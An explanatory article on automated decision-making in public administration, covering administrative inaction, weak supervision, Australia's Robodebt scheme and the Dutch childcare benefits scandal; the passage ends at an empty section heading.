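# Automated Decision-Making in Public Administration: Inaction, Weak Supervision and Procedural Safeguards

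## Automated administrative decisions, inaction and weak supervision: the basic terms

Automated decision-making in public administration is the use of software to make or largely determine a decision about a person or firm. Tax offices, benefit agencies, immigration departments and local councils use such software to grant or refuse applications, stop payments, reclaim money and choose whom to investigate. Some programs apply a few fixed rules, while others use thousands of past cases to predict how a new one will turn out.

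Authorities that rely on automated decision-making tend to fail either by not acting when the law requires them to or by not properly checking what the system decides. Both failures occurred in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised unlawful debts against benefit recipients, and in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly demanded full repayment from thousands of families. Both also occur without computers, and most of the law that applies to them predates the software.

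### How an authority makes a decision

The Council of Europe's handbook on administrative law, *The Administration and You* (2024), uses the term "administrative decision" mainly for a decision that a public authority takes about one or more particular people or companies. Examples include decisions on building permits, school places, tax assessments and passports. A model code attached to the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2007)7* (2007), on good administration, sets out the usual course of such a decision. The recommendation does not bind the member states, whose own laws contain the enforceable rules, but it gives a fair outline of what most of them expect.

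The decision-making process begins when someone applies or when the authority acts on its own initiative. If someone applies, the authority should acknowledge the application and indicate when it expects to decide. It then establishes the facts and applies the law to them. If the decision will adversely affect the person, the authority should normally hear them first. It must give reasons, meaning the factual and legal grounds, then notify the person and explain how and by when to appeal. The decision may then go to merits review, where the reviewer considers whether it was right and can replace it, or to judicial review, where a court considers whether it was lawful.

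At some point in this sequence, the law often leaves room for discretion, which is a legal power to choose between outcomes in light of the person's circumstances. A single word can create it. If a statute provides that an agency "must" cancel a payment after three missed appointments, an official has little to weigh once the third is missed. If the word is "may" instead, the official has to consider whether cancellation suits this person's case, so software that cancels automatically after three missed appointments breaks the law even when its count is correct.

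### The systems in use, and where they enter

A decision is fully automated when no official takes part in the individual case, and partly automated when an official takes part but the system supplies a score or recommendation, or carries out a later step. Full automation is uncommon. In many countries, the closest example is the speed camera that detects an offence and triggers a ticket by post. Authorities mostly use these systems earlier in the procedure, to open or investigate a case, according to *Evolving AI-based Automation* (Galetta and Hofmann, 2023). An official still signs the decision, but the system may already have determined most of its content. Automation changes little about who is legally responsible for the result. The Council of Europe advises treating a decision made through an algorithm as if public officials had made it.

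The oldest systems apply fixed rules that programmers wrote in advance. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which enforces the job-search duties of people on unemployment benefits, largely works this way. Job seekers who miss appointments or other compulsory tasks collect demerit points and can end up in a "Penalty Zone", where a third failure means losing the payment unless an official finds that they had a reasonable excuse. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how the software cancels the payment as soon as the official records that there was no such excuse.

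Data matching comes at the start of the process, when an authority compares records from different sources and opens an investigation if it finds a discrepancy. In 2025 the British tax authority, HMRC, used airline data held by the Home Office, the interior ministry, to look for Child Benefit claimants who had moved abroad. Between August and October it opened 23,794 enquiries, suspending each family's payments at the outset and asking for proof of residence. The National Audit Office, in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), estimated that 38% of the cases investigated proved ineligible, while 59% were either eligible or dropped out after a check of pay records. A discrepancy between two databases is only a reason to ask for more information. Airline data record an intention to travel, so a cancelled trip can look like a departure. A family that flew out of Belfast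 and came home by road from Dublin could also appear never to have returned.

A risk score is a number or category that a system assigns to a case to predict fraud, error, need or danger. Officials may set the weights by hand, or a machine-learning model may derive them from past cases. Authorities usually use scores before any investigation, to choose which cases to open when they lack the staff to examine them all. In an example from Galetta and Hofmann, the Italian energy regulator ARERA relied on AI tools to choose which companies to scrutinise. Such a tool makes no finding against anyone. It relies on correlations in old data, which can justify a closer look at a company or person but cannot establish a fact about them, and problems arise when officials treat a high score as proof.

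Language models are the newest of these tools, and they mostly read and summarise. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two. One summarises the transcript of an asylum interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other finds and summarises official information about conditions in the applicant's country. Both deal with the facts of the case, before the official decides. Specialists read every interview summary before the pilot's caseworkers could use it and withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament in April 2026, the responsible minister, Norris (2026), described the summarising tool as an aid that cannot be used to decide a claim. The campaigners Alsherif and Deen (2026) argue in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that using both tools in casework could be unlawful. The minister's description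 is correct but incomplete, because an official who never reads that an applicant was tortured will not take it into account when deciding the claim.

### The case for automation

The plainest argument for automation is speed. In the asylum pilots, caseworkers with the tools spent on average 23 minutes less per case on reviewing transcripts and 37 minutes less on country research than colleagues without them. MHCLG Digital's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026), from the British housing ministry that funded the work, reports that a planning tool in Cambridge summarised three public consultations in 16 minutes, a job that took staff 18.5 hours. These figures measure single tasks. The Home Office relied on times that its caseworkers logged themselves, and it wanted a larger sample before judging value for money. Still, people waiting for asylum or a disability payment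 suffer from the wait itself, and faster work helps authorities meet their legal duty to decide within a reasonable time. Galetta and Hofmann suggest that the law might in some instances require an administration to automate, because it could not otherwise fulfil its duties.

A program that applies fixed rules also treats like cases alike, whereas two officials in different towns may read the same income rule differently. In Norway, software already makes most tax decisions on individuals and handles more than 70% of applications to the state student loan fund. Ferrari Zumbini (2026), in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Comparative Studies*, adds that algorithms can neutralise the bias of individual officials, provided nobody has built bias into the algorithm.

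The same author gives an example of consistency going wrong. Under a 2015 law, Italy used an algorithm to assign newly recruited teachers to schools by rank and preference. It sent some highly ranked teachers far from home while giving lower-ranked ones their first choice. Italy's highest administrative court annulled the assignments because the ministry had not made the software's criteria public and had provided no meaningful human supervision, though the court did not object to algorithms in general.

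It also matters what an authority would do instead. One alternative to matching travel data was to make all of the families who receive Child Benefit, about 6.9 million, prove their eligibility again at intervals. HMRC estimated overpayments through fraud and error at £270 million in 2024–25, or 2% of spending. The 2024 pilot combined data matching with human checking, and experienced staff checked pay records before contacting anyone. It achieved a respectable result, with 61% of enquiries finding an ineligible claim, against 50% in HMRC's other Child Benefit checks.

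### Four forms of inaction

Administrative inaction is an authority's failure to do what the law requires of it. The Council of Europe's 2007 recommendation lists "official inaction" and delay among the kinds of maladministration that states must be able to sanction. The Council's earlier *Recommendation Rec(2004)20* (2004), on judicial review, counts an omission as an administrative act where the authority has a duty to carry out a procedure after a request, so a court can review the authority's failure to respond.

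The simplest form of inaction is an authority's failure to answer an application or objection. According to the memorandum to the Council of Europe's *Draft Recommendation Rec(2004)… of the Committee of Ministers to member states* (2004), the person affected should be able to go to a tribunal if the authority has not answered within a period fixed by law. Some legal systems go further and treat silence as a refusal or an approval.

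A late decision is different because the answer does come, and may even be favourable, but the person has gone without in the meantime. Of the enquiries that confirmed a family's eligibility, HMRC had finished about 76% by mid-November 2025 and 93% by the end of December. The remaining families waited into the new year for confirmation. Whether a wait is unlawful depends on the statutory deadline or, where there is none, on what a court considers reasonable.

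An authority may also fail to respond to a warning or a known fault. This is more serious with an automated system, which keeps making decisions when its owners do nothing, whereas in a paper-based office decisions would stop. In September 2023 outside lawyers warned Australia's employment department that its benefit cancellations might be unlawful. The department paused them in July 2024, almost ten months later. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have paused them after the first warning, but considered that it certainly should have done so after draft legal advice in March 2024, and that by continuing it had passed the risk of error to job seekers. HMRC, by contrast, changed its process within two to four weeks of the first signs of trouble.

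The remaining form is failure to put a legal change or a required safeguard into effect. The Australian cancellations were doubtful because in April 2022 Parliament had replaced "must" with "may" in the relevant section, which required officials to consider whether cancellation was the appropriate response to a person's failure. The employment department believed that the amendment merely supported existing practice, so neither it nor Services Australia, the agency that pays the benefits, changed the software or the procedure. The system went on cancelling payments, and 964 people lost theirs. The same Act required the head of the department to issue digital protections for job seekers, covering natural justice, privacy and freedom from bias, among other things. More than three years later, these did not exist. The department said it was waiting for government-wide rules on automation, but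 the Ombudsman replied that it could have issued the protections and revised them afterwards. In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*, the department (DEWR) has promised that in 2026 it will remove automated steps where the law requires it and pay compensation.

The 2004 definition fits some of these forms better than others. Because it depends on a request, it fits the case of an applicant who gets no reply. It fits poorly when a ministry fails to update its software after the law changes, because nobody files a request for an update, and the people the old version harms may not know that the law has changed.

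### Three levels of supervision

Supervision means checking and correcting automated decisions. It happens at three levels: review of individual cases, oversight of the system as a whole, and external oversight of the agency.

In a single case, an official checks the system's output before it takes effect. In HMRC's pilot, this was the pay-record check, which removed 12% of matches because the claimant evidently still had a job in Britain. The characteristic weakness of such checks is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, or to miss what it did not flag. People are bad at noticing this bias in themselves, so it is only partly reassuring that none of the asylum caseworkers whom the Home Office interviewed felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions.

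Supervising the system means checking whether its decisions are right in general and still match the law. It requires someone with the authority to change or stop the software. HMRC had appointed no single senior official to answer for the travel-data project. When it did not have enough experienced staff for the full rollout, operational managers moved the pay-record check to the end of the process because they thought it was too complicated for temporary staff. They did not formally assess the risk, and eligible families lost payments that the earlier check would have protected.

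Courts, auditors, data protection authorities and ombudsmen supervise the agency from outside. Some can open an own-motion investigation, which does not require a complaint, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman did in Australia. Outside supervisors depend heavily on what the agency tells them. A cross-government board approved HMRC's rollout based on the pilot, and the scheme it approved included an upfront pay-record check. HMRC ran the scheme without that check, and the approval did not oblige it to report such changes.

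### How one failure feeds the other

A hypothetical case shows the difference between inaction and weak supervision. A city pays a heating allowance. Each month, its software compares the list of recipients with the address register and flags anyone who seems to have moved. A clerk must confirm each flag before the payment stops. In March the city renumbers a block of flats, and the software flags all sixty households in it. The clerk has four hundred flags to clear that day and confirms these sixty without opening a file. The city acted promptly but wrongly, so the failure is weak supervision rather than inaction.

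A tenant objects and encloses the lease, but nobody replies. The staff who keep the address register realise what has happened and write to the allowance office, but nobody there switches off the match. This is inaction, and better checking of the original flags would not fix it, because the city now has the evidence and does nothing with it.

The sixty wrong stops produce many objections, and the office that handles them falls further behind. HMRC had a similar problem in the first rollout, when it took more than 22,500 calls from claimants and stopped opening new enquiries while staff worked through the existing ones. The backlog in turn weakens supervision. In the invented city, the objections are the best evidence that the flags are unreliable, but while they go unanswered, the city's statistics show hardly any errors, so the clerk's manager sees no reason to allow more time per file.

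## Robodebt: an unlawful automated debt scheme and the warnings that went unheeded

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian government scheme that pursued social security overpayments between 2015 and 2019. Its software compared the income that benefit recipients had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed and the recipient did not explain why, the software calculated a debt from the person's average income. An average could not establish that a person owed a debt, and government lawyers had raised this problem before the scheme began.

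The fullest account comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) sets out its findings year by year. The Department of Human Services, now Services Australia, paid the benefits and ran the scheme. The Department of Social Services was responsible for the law governing the benefits.

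### The human checks that Robodebt removed

Human Services had matched its data with the tax office's for years. The matching produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year, far more than staff could examine, so they chose the 20,000 or so that looked most likely to involve a large overpayment. A compliance officer read the file and contacted the recipient to see whether the difference had a simple explanation. If it did not, the officer required more detailed pay records from the employer before a debt could be raised. Officers occasionally made legitimate use of income averaging, usually with the person's agreement and other evidence that the earnings had been regular.

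Under Robodebt, the Department of Human Services could raise a debt without an officer reading the file or contacting the employer. The main evidence was the total pay the employer had reported for the year, which the department could act on without confirming it. Recipients received a letter with the figure and instructions to respond online. The designers left the compliance division's telephone number off the letter because the projected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The department also no longer limited its checks to one recent year and went back to 2010–11.

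The original plan was for 866,857 reviews covering three financial years. At the old rate, officers would have completed about 60,000 in that time. Once the online system was fully running, in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week, roughly the number of files it had previously reviewed in a year. According to the overview in Tasmanian Times, officials based the expected savings on the mistaken assumption that hundreds of thousands of discrepancies meant as many debts. A discrepancy did not necessarily involve an overpayment, and earlier reviews had probably already found most of the money.

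### Why an average could not prove a debt

Australian law sets most income-tested benefits fortnight by fortnight, according to what the person actually earned in each one. The tax office's figure was a total for a longer period, often the whole financial year. To compare it with fortnightly earnings, the software divided the total evenly among the fortnights.

Suppose a woman works from July to December and earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or A$13,000 in all. She then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the financial year, truthfully declaring no earnings. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year. Averaging that over 26 fortnights makes it appear that she earned A$500 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing.

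The size of the resulting debt depends on the income test. Under a hypothetical test, simpler than the real one, the recipient can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, then loses 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. An income of A$500 a fortnight would therefore reduce her benefit by A$200. Over 13 fortnights, the software calculates an overpayment of A$2,600, and the 10% penalty that Robodebt usually added brings the demand to A$2,860, even though she owes nothing.

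The reported total of A$13,000 fits her true history and one in which she earned A$500 in all 26 fortnights and hid half of it equally well. Only further evidence, such as payslips, can show which happened. Averaging assumes that her income was steady, which the department would have needed to prove.

More precise dates would have solved the problem in this example. The software averaged earnings over the period the employer reported, so if the employer had reported July to December, the earnings would have fallen in the right half of the year. But employers could report the whole financial year, and exact dates would not have helped a casual worker whose hours changed from one fortnight to the next.

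In 2014, Human Services compared debts calculated by averaging with manually calculated ones and found that just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department. That percentage doesn't show how large the differences were or whom they favoured, but it was ample reason not to rely on an average without other evidence.

### How the burden of proof moved to the recipient

An authority that wants money back ordinarily has to show that the person owes it. Under the old procedure, the compliance officer met this burden of proof by collecting evidence. Robodebt required the recipient to disprove the debt instead. If they did not answer, or could not supply details that the department accepted, the department used their averaged income.

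Answering the letter could be just as harmful. It asked recipients to confirm their employer's name and the amount they had earned. The woman in the example would have confirmed the A$13,000 because it was correct, with no warning on the screen that the department was about to spread it across the year.

People who disputed the figure had to document earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help. Many former recipients never saw the letter because Human Services sent it to old addresses or to online accounts they no longer checked. In the 2015 pilots, about 60% of people did not respond. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those the online system had processed.

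The penalty also had no basis, because it required proof that the recipient had failed to report a change in income, and an average could not prove that. Debt notices did not explain the calculation, so people could hardly check it. The department took instalments out of current benefits, seized tax refunds and used debt collectors, who were sometimes the first to tell people they had a debt.

### 2014–2015: legal advice that did not reach Cabinet

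The idea came from the compliance branch of Human Services. In June 2014 its officials, who were not lawyers, wrote that the law already allowed averaging, relying on a section that permitted it only in specified circumstances. Social Services consulted its own lawyers, who advised in late 2014 that a debt calculated by averaging over a year might not be consistent with the legislation. Its policy staff added that the amount of the debt might be wrong.

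In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, received a briefing that said the plan would need a change in the law. It was not obvious from the wording that averaging was the reason. Morrison signed the briefing on 20 February and agreed that the departments should work on the necessary changes. But by 3 March officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal that said no legislation was required. The final version did not mention averaging and contained a false assurance that the department would assess income as before. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

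Social Services was well placed to stop the scheme at this point because it had the legal advice and was responsible for the legislation. Its deputy secretary, Serena Wilson, told the Royal Commission that she had not known averaging would go ahead. The Commission accepted this but concluded that she had avoided asking too closely because Human Services was resisting the advice and the minister wanted the proposal. Morrison could have asked why a plan that needed new legislation in February no longer needed it in March. Other members of Cabinet had no such reason for suspicion.

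The lawful route was also unattractive because Parliament would have had to retrospectively change the rules under which people had received their benefits, and the government would have had to defend this in public. The expected savings exceeded A$1 billion.

More warnings came from inside Human Services once the work began. Staff drafted a briefing on the disappointing pilots for the department's head, Kathryn Campbell, but a manager decided not to send it. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her superiors in 2016 that the new process missed information needed to calculate debts. She wrote directly to Campbell in January 2017. The Royal Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with Taylor's concerns.

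### 2016–2017: tribunal decisions that changed only single cases

People with a Robodebt could apply for merits review by the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. From 2016, several of its members set debts aside because an average alone was no evidence of what someone had earned. On 8 March 2017 the tribunal member Terry Carney, a law professor, gave detailed reasons for concluding that the method was unlawful.

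Human Services could have appealed to the tribunal's higher tier or stopped averaging, but it did neither. It carried out the tribunal's orders in the individual cases, collecting other evidence where told to, and kept averaging in all other cases. Yet the law required Social Services to have due regard to relevant tribunal decisions when it applied policy, and an arrangement between the departments required Human Services to pass on any decisions that raised a significant legal problem. Social Services took little interest until mid-2018.

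According to the Royal Commission, quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the department did not appeal partly because it had something to gain by not doing so. The tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions, but an appeal would have made the reasoning public. Internal supervision was also poor. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted she had never read the March 2017 decision. Annette Musolino, the department's chief counsel, received a summary by May 2017 and later accepted that she had failed to set up a system for monitoring the legal issues in such cases.

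In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the minister Bill Shorten, a political opponent of the governments that ran the scheme, cited the inquiry's count of at least 424 tribunal cases on income averaging. Each successful applicant had to make sense of an obscure debt notice and go through an appeal procedure. The rulings did not help people who did not appeal.

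### 2017: the ombudsman's inquiry

By January 2017, newspapers were running many stories about wrong debts. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, had explained the averaging error in a letter to the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, in December 2016. The Royal Commission considered that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point. Tudge made the scheme easier to use and reintroduced a manual step before an averaged debt was raised, but he would not reconsider averaging itself.

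The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an own-motion investigation that covered the scheme's legality. On 16 January, officials from Social Services met the ombudsman's staff without mentioning the 2014 advice. The officials then obtained new advice from one of the lawyers who had worked on the 2014 advice. She wrote that averaging was now acceptable as a last resort when a recipient had not provided information, but she cited no statute or case.

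When the ombudsman's office asked for the department's legal advice in February, Social Services at first prepared to send both documents. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the Royal Commission found that Wilson decided to withhold the 2014 advice. The office pressed again, and on 1 March officials supplied that advice and explained why the two documents contradicted each other. They said Human Services had since given recipients a chance to correct the tax data, which had met the earlier concerns, but that chance had been part of the plan from the start.

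The acting head of Human Services had asked for legal advice on 6 January, apparently the first such request in the department. The Royal Commission found that Campbell stopped work on the advice because she feared what the ombudsman might learn. The department's lawyers had developed only weak arguments for averaging, and Musolino did not tell senior management this in writing.

The ombudsman's report of April 2017 criticised many technical faults but accepted that the system's rules reflected the law. Ministers cited the report against critics for the next two years. The departments' deception explains much, but not all, of the ombudsman's acceptance of the rules. By March he had two conflicting pieces of legal advice and a poor explanation for the conflict, but he chose not to question the scheme's legality in his report. He relied heavily on a letter in which the head of Social Services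 vouched for the scheme without checking.

He nearly corrected this in February 2019, when a draft of his follow-up report included a section on legality. The new head of Human Services, Renée Leon, replied that the legal position was "not uncertain", and he removed the section. Two weeks later, Leon received advice from government lawyers that contradicted her assurance, but she did not tell him.

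### 2018: outside legal advice left in draft

Lawyers outside government continued to criticise the method. The barrister Peter Hanks criticised it at a conference in July 2017, and a summary reached Campbell the same evening. An article Carney published in April 2018 alarmed several officials in Social Services. One of them had already asked for permission to seek outside advice and been refused, but in July a more senior official agreed.

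On 14 August 2018, the law firm Clayton Utz sent draft advice that the department could not determine entitlement by averaging employers' figures from the tax office. Officials planned a submission to the minister but never sent it. Social Services paid the firm's invoice and left the advice in draft for more than a year, while Human Services continued to raise debts.

Anyone who took the draft advice to the minister could have forced a decision, but the department's lawyers customarily let the branch that had requested the advice decide what to do with it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme suggested that the official in charge may have hesitated because the advice would be highly awkward for Campbell, who had moved to head Social Services in September 2017. It recommended that departments either finalise such drafts within three months or record why they had not. This would at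 least leave a written decision for which someone was answerable.

### 2019: the court cases and the Solicitor-General

In February 2019 a recipient named Masterton applied to the Federal Court for judicial review of her debt. The government's lawyers advised on 27 March that she had good prospects of success. Human Services recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before the court could rule on averaging. It also decided to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's senior counsel, but took five months to send the instructions.

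Deanna Amato brought a second case in June. In advice received on 24 September, the Solicitor-General concluded that averaged tax data could not support a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady fortnightly income over exactly the period the employer had reported. Leon gave the advice to her minister, Stuart Robert, on 29 October, and Social Services received it on 7 November. On 19 November, eight weeks after the advice, Robert announced that the government would no longer raise debts based solely on the tax data. The government then settled Amato's case and agreed to a court declaration that averaging could not establish a debt.

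Leon could have shortened those eight weeks. The Royal Commission found no bad faith in the delay and thought it might partly reflect a culture in both departments that discouraged bad news. The litigation succeeded where tribunal cases had failed because a public judgment on the method would have affected every debt. Cancelling one applicant's debt did not remove that risk, since another applicant could sue.

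### People affected and sums raised

The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled a further A$1.751 billion in debts. Together, these debts, which were based wholly or partly on averaging, came to about A$2.5 billion. The wider budget package was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. By September 2019 the agency had spent A$606 million on the scheme and recovered A$785 million, slightly more than the government later refunded.

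Much of the damage followed the warnings of early 2017, by which time the online system had produced averaged debts for fewer than 100,000 people. Besides the financial harm, recipients described fear, shame and a feeling that the state had accused them of a crime. The mothers of two young men who died by suicide gave evidence about the scheme's part in their sons' deaths. The Royal Commission knew of a third death that appeared to have resulted from a Robodebt letter and was confident there had been others, though nobody could give a reliable number.

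### Findings on individuals

The Royal Commission held several officials and ministers responsible. It concluded that Mark Withnell, the Human Services manager who helped to draft the Cabinet proposal, set out to mislead Cabinet, and that Campbell knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. It found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to make an obvious inquiry, and it rejected part of his evidence as untrue. It also found that Tudge had abused his power by using recipients' personal information in the media to discourage criticism, and that Robert had publicly cited debt-accuracy figures that he knew could not be right. But it found that Marise Payne, the minister for human services in 2015, had been entitled to rely on the assurances in the proposal.

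The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme referred several people to other bodies in a sealed chapter of its report. The Australian Public Service Commission, which enforces the conduct rules for officials, finished its inquiries in September 2024 with fines and demotions but no dismissals. In April 2024 the National Anti-Corruption Commission decided not to investigate the six people referred to it. After complaints, its inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and an independent delegate reconsidered the decision. An investigation began in April 2025.

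The National Anti-Corruption Commission published its results in March 2026 in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). It found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials while the Cabinet submission was being prepared, and Wilson had intentionally misled the ombudsman. The commission found that the other four, Campbell, Morrison, Musolino and the Social Services official Catherine Halbert, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. The sealed chapter also became public, as Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public* describes.

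The two inquiries asked different questions, so their findings can differ without contradicting each other. An official may fail badly at a job without meeting the legal definition of corrupt conduct. The inquiries also disagreed about what people intended, and the Royal Commission's conclusions on intent call for some caution. For example, it inferred that Campbell had stopped the consultancy PwC from delivering a nearly finished report critical of the scheme. When the National Anti-Corruption Commission demanded PwC's records, none of the documents the firm produced mentioned such an instruction.

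The investigators did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. They had applied the civil standard of proof, the balance of probabilities, and key statements that the two had made to them would not have been admissible in a criminal court. The investigators made no recommendations because the government had already changed its procedures for budget proposals and for dealing with the ombudsman. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* describes the publication of the findings as the end of the government's review of Robodebt.

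### Whether automation was to blame

Robodebt can be seen as a failure of law and politics in which the computer played a minor part. The central calculation was a division that anyone could do by hand, and officials instructed to average made the same mistake as the software. From July 2015, a year before the online system existed, staff ran a manual version that relied on averaging far more than the department ever had. After Tudge introduced a manual step in 2017, the department still used averaging in roughly 52% to 66% of its debt calculations over the three financial years from 2017–18.

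Automation nevertheless explains much of the scheme's scale. When every review took an officer's time, the department had to concentrate on the strongest cases. Cheap letters and automatic calculations made weak cases worth pursuing too, and the government approved the scheme expecting most of the work to happen online. Removing the officers also removed a safeguard. In the earlier example, one call from an officer to the employer would have established that the woman stopped work in December and ended the case.

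The objection is right about the source of the illegality, and this affects what supervision has to cover. A test of whether the software applied its rules correctly could have found technical faults, such as earnings counted twice because an employer's name did not match. It would have passed the averaging, which worked as designed, and the later benefit cancellations, where the software applied a rule after Parliament had changed it. The Royal Commission proposed a legal framework for automation and a body to audit it. Such an audit would have to compare the rules with the statute as well as the software with the rules. For Robodebt, comparing the rules with the statute required no access to the code, since lawyers at Social Services had identified the problem from a description of the plan.

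## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: risk scores, full repayment and late correction

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, or *toeslagenaffaire*, concerns the tax authority's treatment of tens of thousands of parents who received help with childcare costs between 2005 and 2019. The authority stopped payments, demanded back whole years of benefit over small defects in the paperwork, and treated many of the parents as fraudsters. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

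In Robodebt, the government tried to avoid a court judgment on its method, whereas the Dutch tax authority sought one. The Netherlands' highest administrative court upheld the authority's strict reading of the law for most of a decade.

The main account of who knew what is *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), a report by a committee of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch Parliament. The committee questioned ministers and senior officials under oath in November 2020, but its remit excluded blacklists and risk profiles. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, had examined some of these issues a few months earlier in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report on how the tax authority used applicants' nationality.

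### A benefit paid in advance and settled later

The benefit covers part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. In 2020 about 583,000 households received it. Parents on the lowest incomes get back up to 96% of their costs, and those on high incomes get back 33.3%. Parents pay the rest as their own contribution. The Ministry of Social Affairs sets the conditions, while a benefits division of the tax authority, under the Ministry of Finance, grants, pays and reclaims the money.

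The division pays an advance, usually before it has checked the claim. Later it calculates the final amount and reclaims any excess, so a parent whose income rises can owe money without anyone having made a mistake. By then the advance has normally gone to the childcare provider. Until 2011 the computer system was so inadequate that the division checked claims only after payment, sometimes five years later.

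The law gave officials little discretion to soften the result. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills and serves as the highest court in benefit cases, recommended a hardship clause that would let the division depart from the standard rules in distressing cases. The government refused, arguing that the division had so many payments to make that it had to work mechanically, and that exceptions would disrupt the work. Members of Parliament considered adding the clause but passed the law without it.

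### How the risk model chose files

In spring 2013 the Dutch media reported that a Bulgarian gang had used false addresses to collect housing and healthcare allowances. The government promised more checks before payment and gave the benefits division €25 million a year to do them, on condition that the division recouped the same amount by paying out less in error. Managers worked towards that target until 2019. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls the target a perverse incentive to seize as much money as possible, whether or not the accusations were correct.

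The division used a risk classification model to choose which applications to check. The model learned from past applications that the division had classed as correct or incorrect. The resulting scorecard assigned points to several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare provider. Each month the model applied the scorecard to new applications and to changes in existing ones, giving each a risk score between 0 and 1.

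Staff then checked the 100 applications with the highest scores, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The division also described the cut-off differently, saying that in principle it checked every application scoring above 0.8 and filled the list with the next-highest scores. Applications with low scores went through automatically.

The official who received a flagged file could examine the application and ask the parent for documents, but could not see which indicators had produced the score. Payment of the new amount could be on hold during this review. Without a specific concern to ask about, such as a nursery 80 kilometres from the family's home, the official had to look for anything that might be wrong. Under the division's repayment rule, almost any defect was enough for a parent to lose the whole benefit.

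One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Not having it raised the score, although an application needed points on several indicators to score highly. The model did not use dual nationality, contrary to some press accounts. It counted a person with a Dutch and a Moroccan passport as Dutch, and it did not distinguish between foreign nationalities.

The regulator could document the use of the nationality indicator from March 2016 to October 2018. The tax authority said it had used the indicator since 2013 but had kept no records of the model's earlier training. It removed the indicator because nationality no longer helped to predict errors, so the model could have kept using nationality if it had still been predictive.

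Nationality is legitimately relevant to the benefit rules, since a foreign parent must be living in the Netherlands lawfully. However, the model had no indicator for lawful residence. The regulator concluded that the division could have used less intrusive information and that the distinction by nationality was discriminatory. The Dutch government accepted that needing nationality to decide entitlement did not justify every other use of it. Yet in August 2021 it told Amnesty that considering Dutch citizenship was not the same as using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty rightly rejected this argument, because a yes-or-no question about Dutch citizenship still sorts people by nationality.

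### Stopping payments to whole groups

Many parents came under suspicion without the use of the model. In the summer of 2013 the tax authority set up a team, known by its Dutch initials CAF, to find organisers of large-scale benefit fraud. The team often investigated childcare providers and childminding agencies. These investigations could lead the benefits division to stop payments to all parents using a provider, before examining any of their cases, and then to search the parents' papers for defects.

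Senior officials discussed this as an "80/20" approach, which assumed that 80% of the parents were in the wrong and 20% were not, but they had no figures to support the ratio. In the team's eleventh case, CAF 11, investigators consulted the fiscal police and prosecutors and concluded that the provider had not committed fraud. The division still pursued several hundred of the provider's customers.

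Officials also searched by nationality themselves. In 2013 the division ordered a monthly count of applicants by nationality, to see whether any group was suddenly applying more often. Amnesty International reports that after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, the division investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

### How a small shortfall became a debt for the whole year

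The debts were so large because the division followed what the Dutch call the all-or-nothing approach. If a parent had not paid the full contribution, or the childcare contract lacked a signature, the division reduced the benefit for the whole year to zero and reclaimed everything it had paid.

Suppose a mother on a low income uses €12,500 of childcare in a year. At the 96% rate, she receives €12,000 and must pay the remaining €500 herself, but she pays only €300. Under the all-or-nothing approach, she must repay the division the full €12,000, sixty times the €200 shortfall, even though her child attended the nursery and the nursery received the money.

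Since December 2019 the division has been able to base the benefit on the childcare costs actually paid. In this example those costs are €12,300. The benefit would be 96% of that, or €11,808, and the mother would have to repay €192.

The old approach was also harshest on the poorest families. A high-income family with the same bill and the same €200 shortfall would have received 33.3% of its costs, so it would have owed about €4,160.

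The statute did not expressly require any of this. In 2009 the division asked the state advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could set the benefit at nil when a parent had paid no contribution. He advised that it could set a lower amount, that it should assess each case individually, and that the law left room for a proportionate award. He also considered the strictest reading arguable, and the division, which regarded these parents as fraudsters, chose that reading and argued for it in court. After the Council of State let it stand, the division extended it to administrative defects, which the court also accepted.

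### The label that ruled out a payment plan

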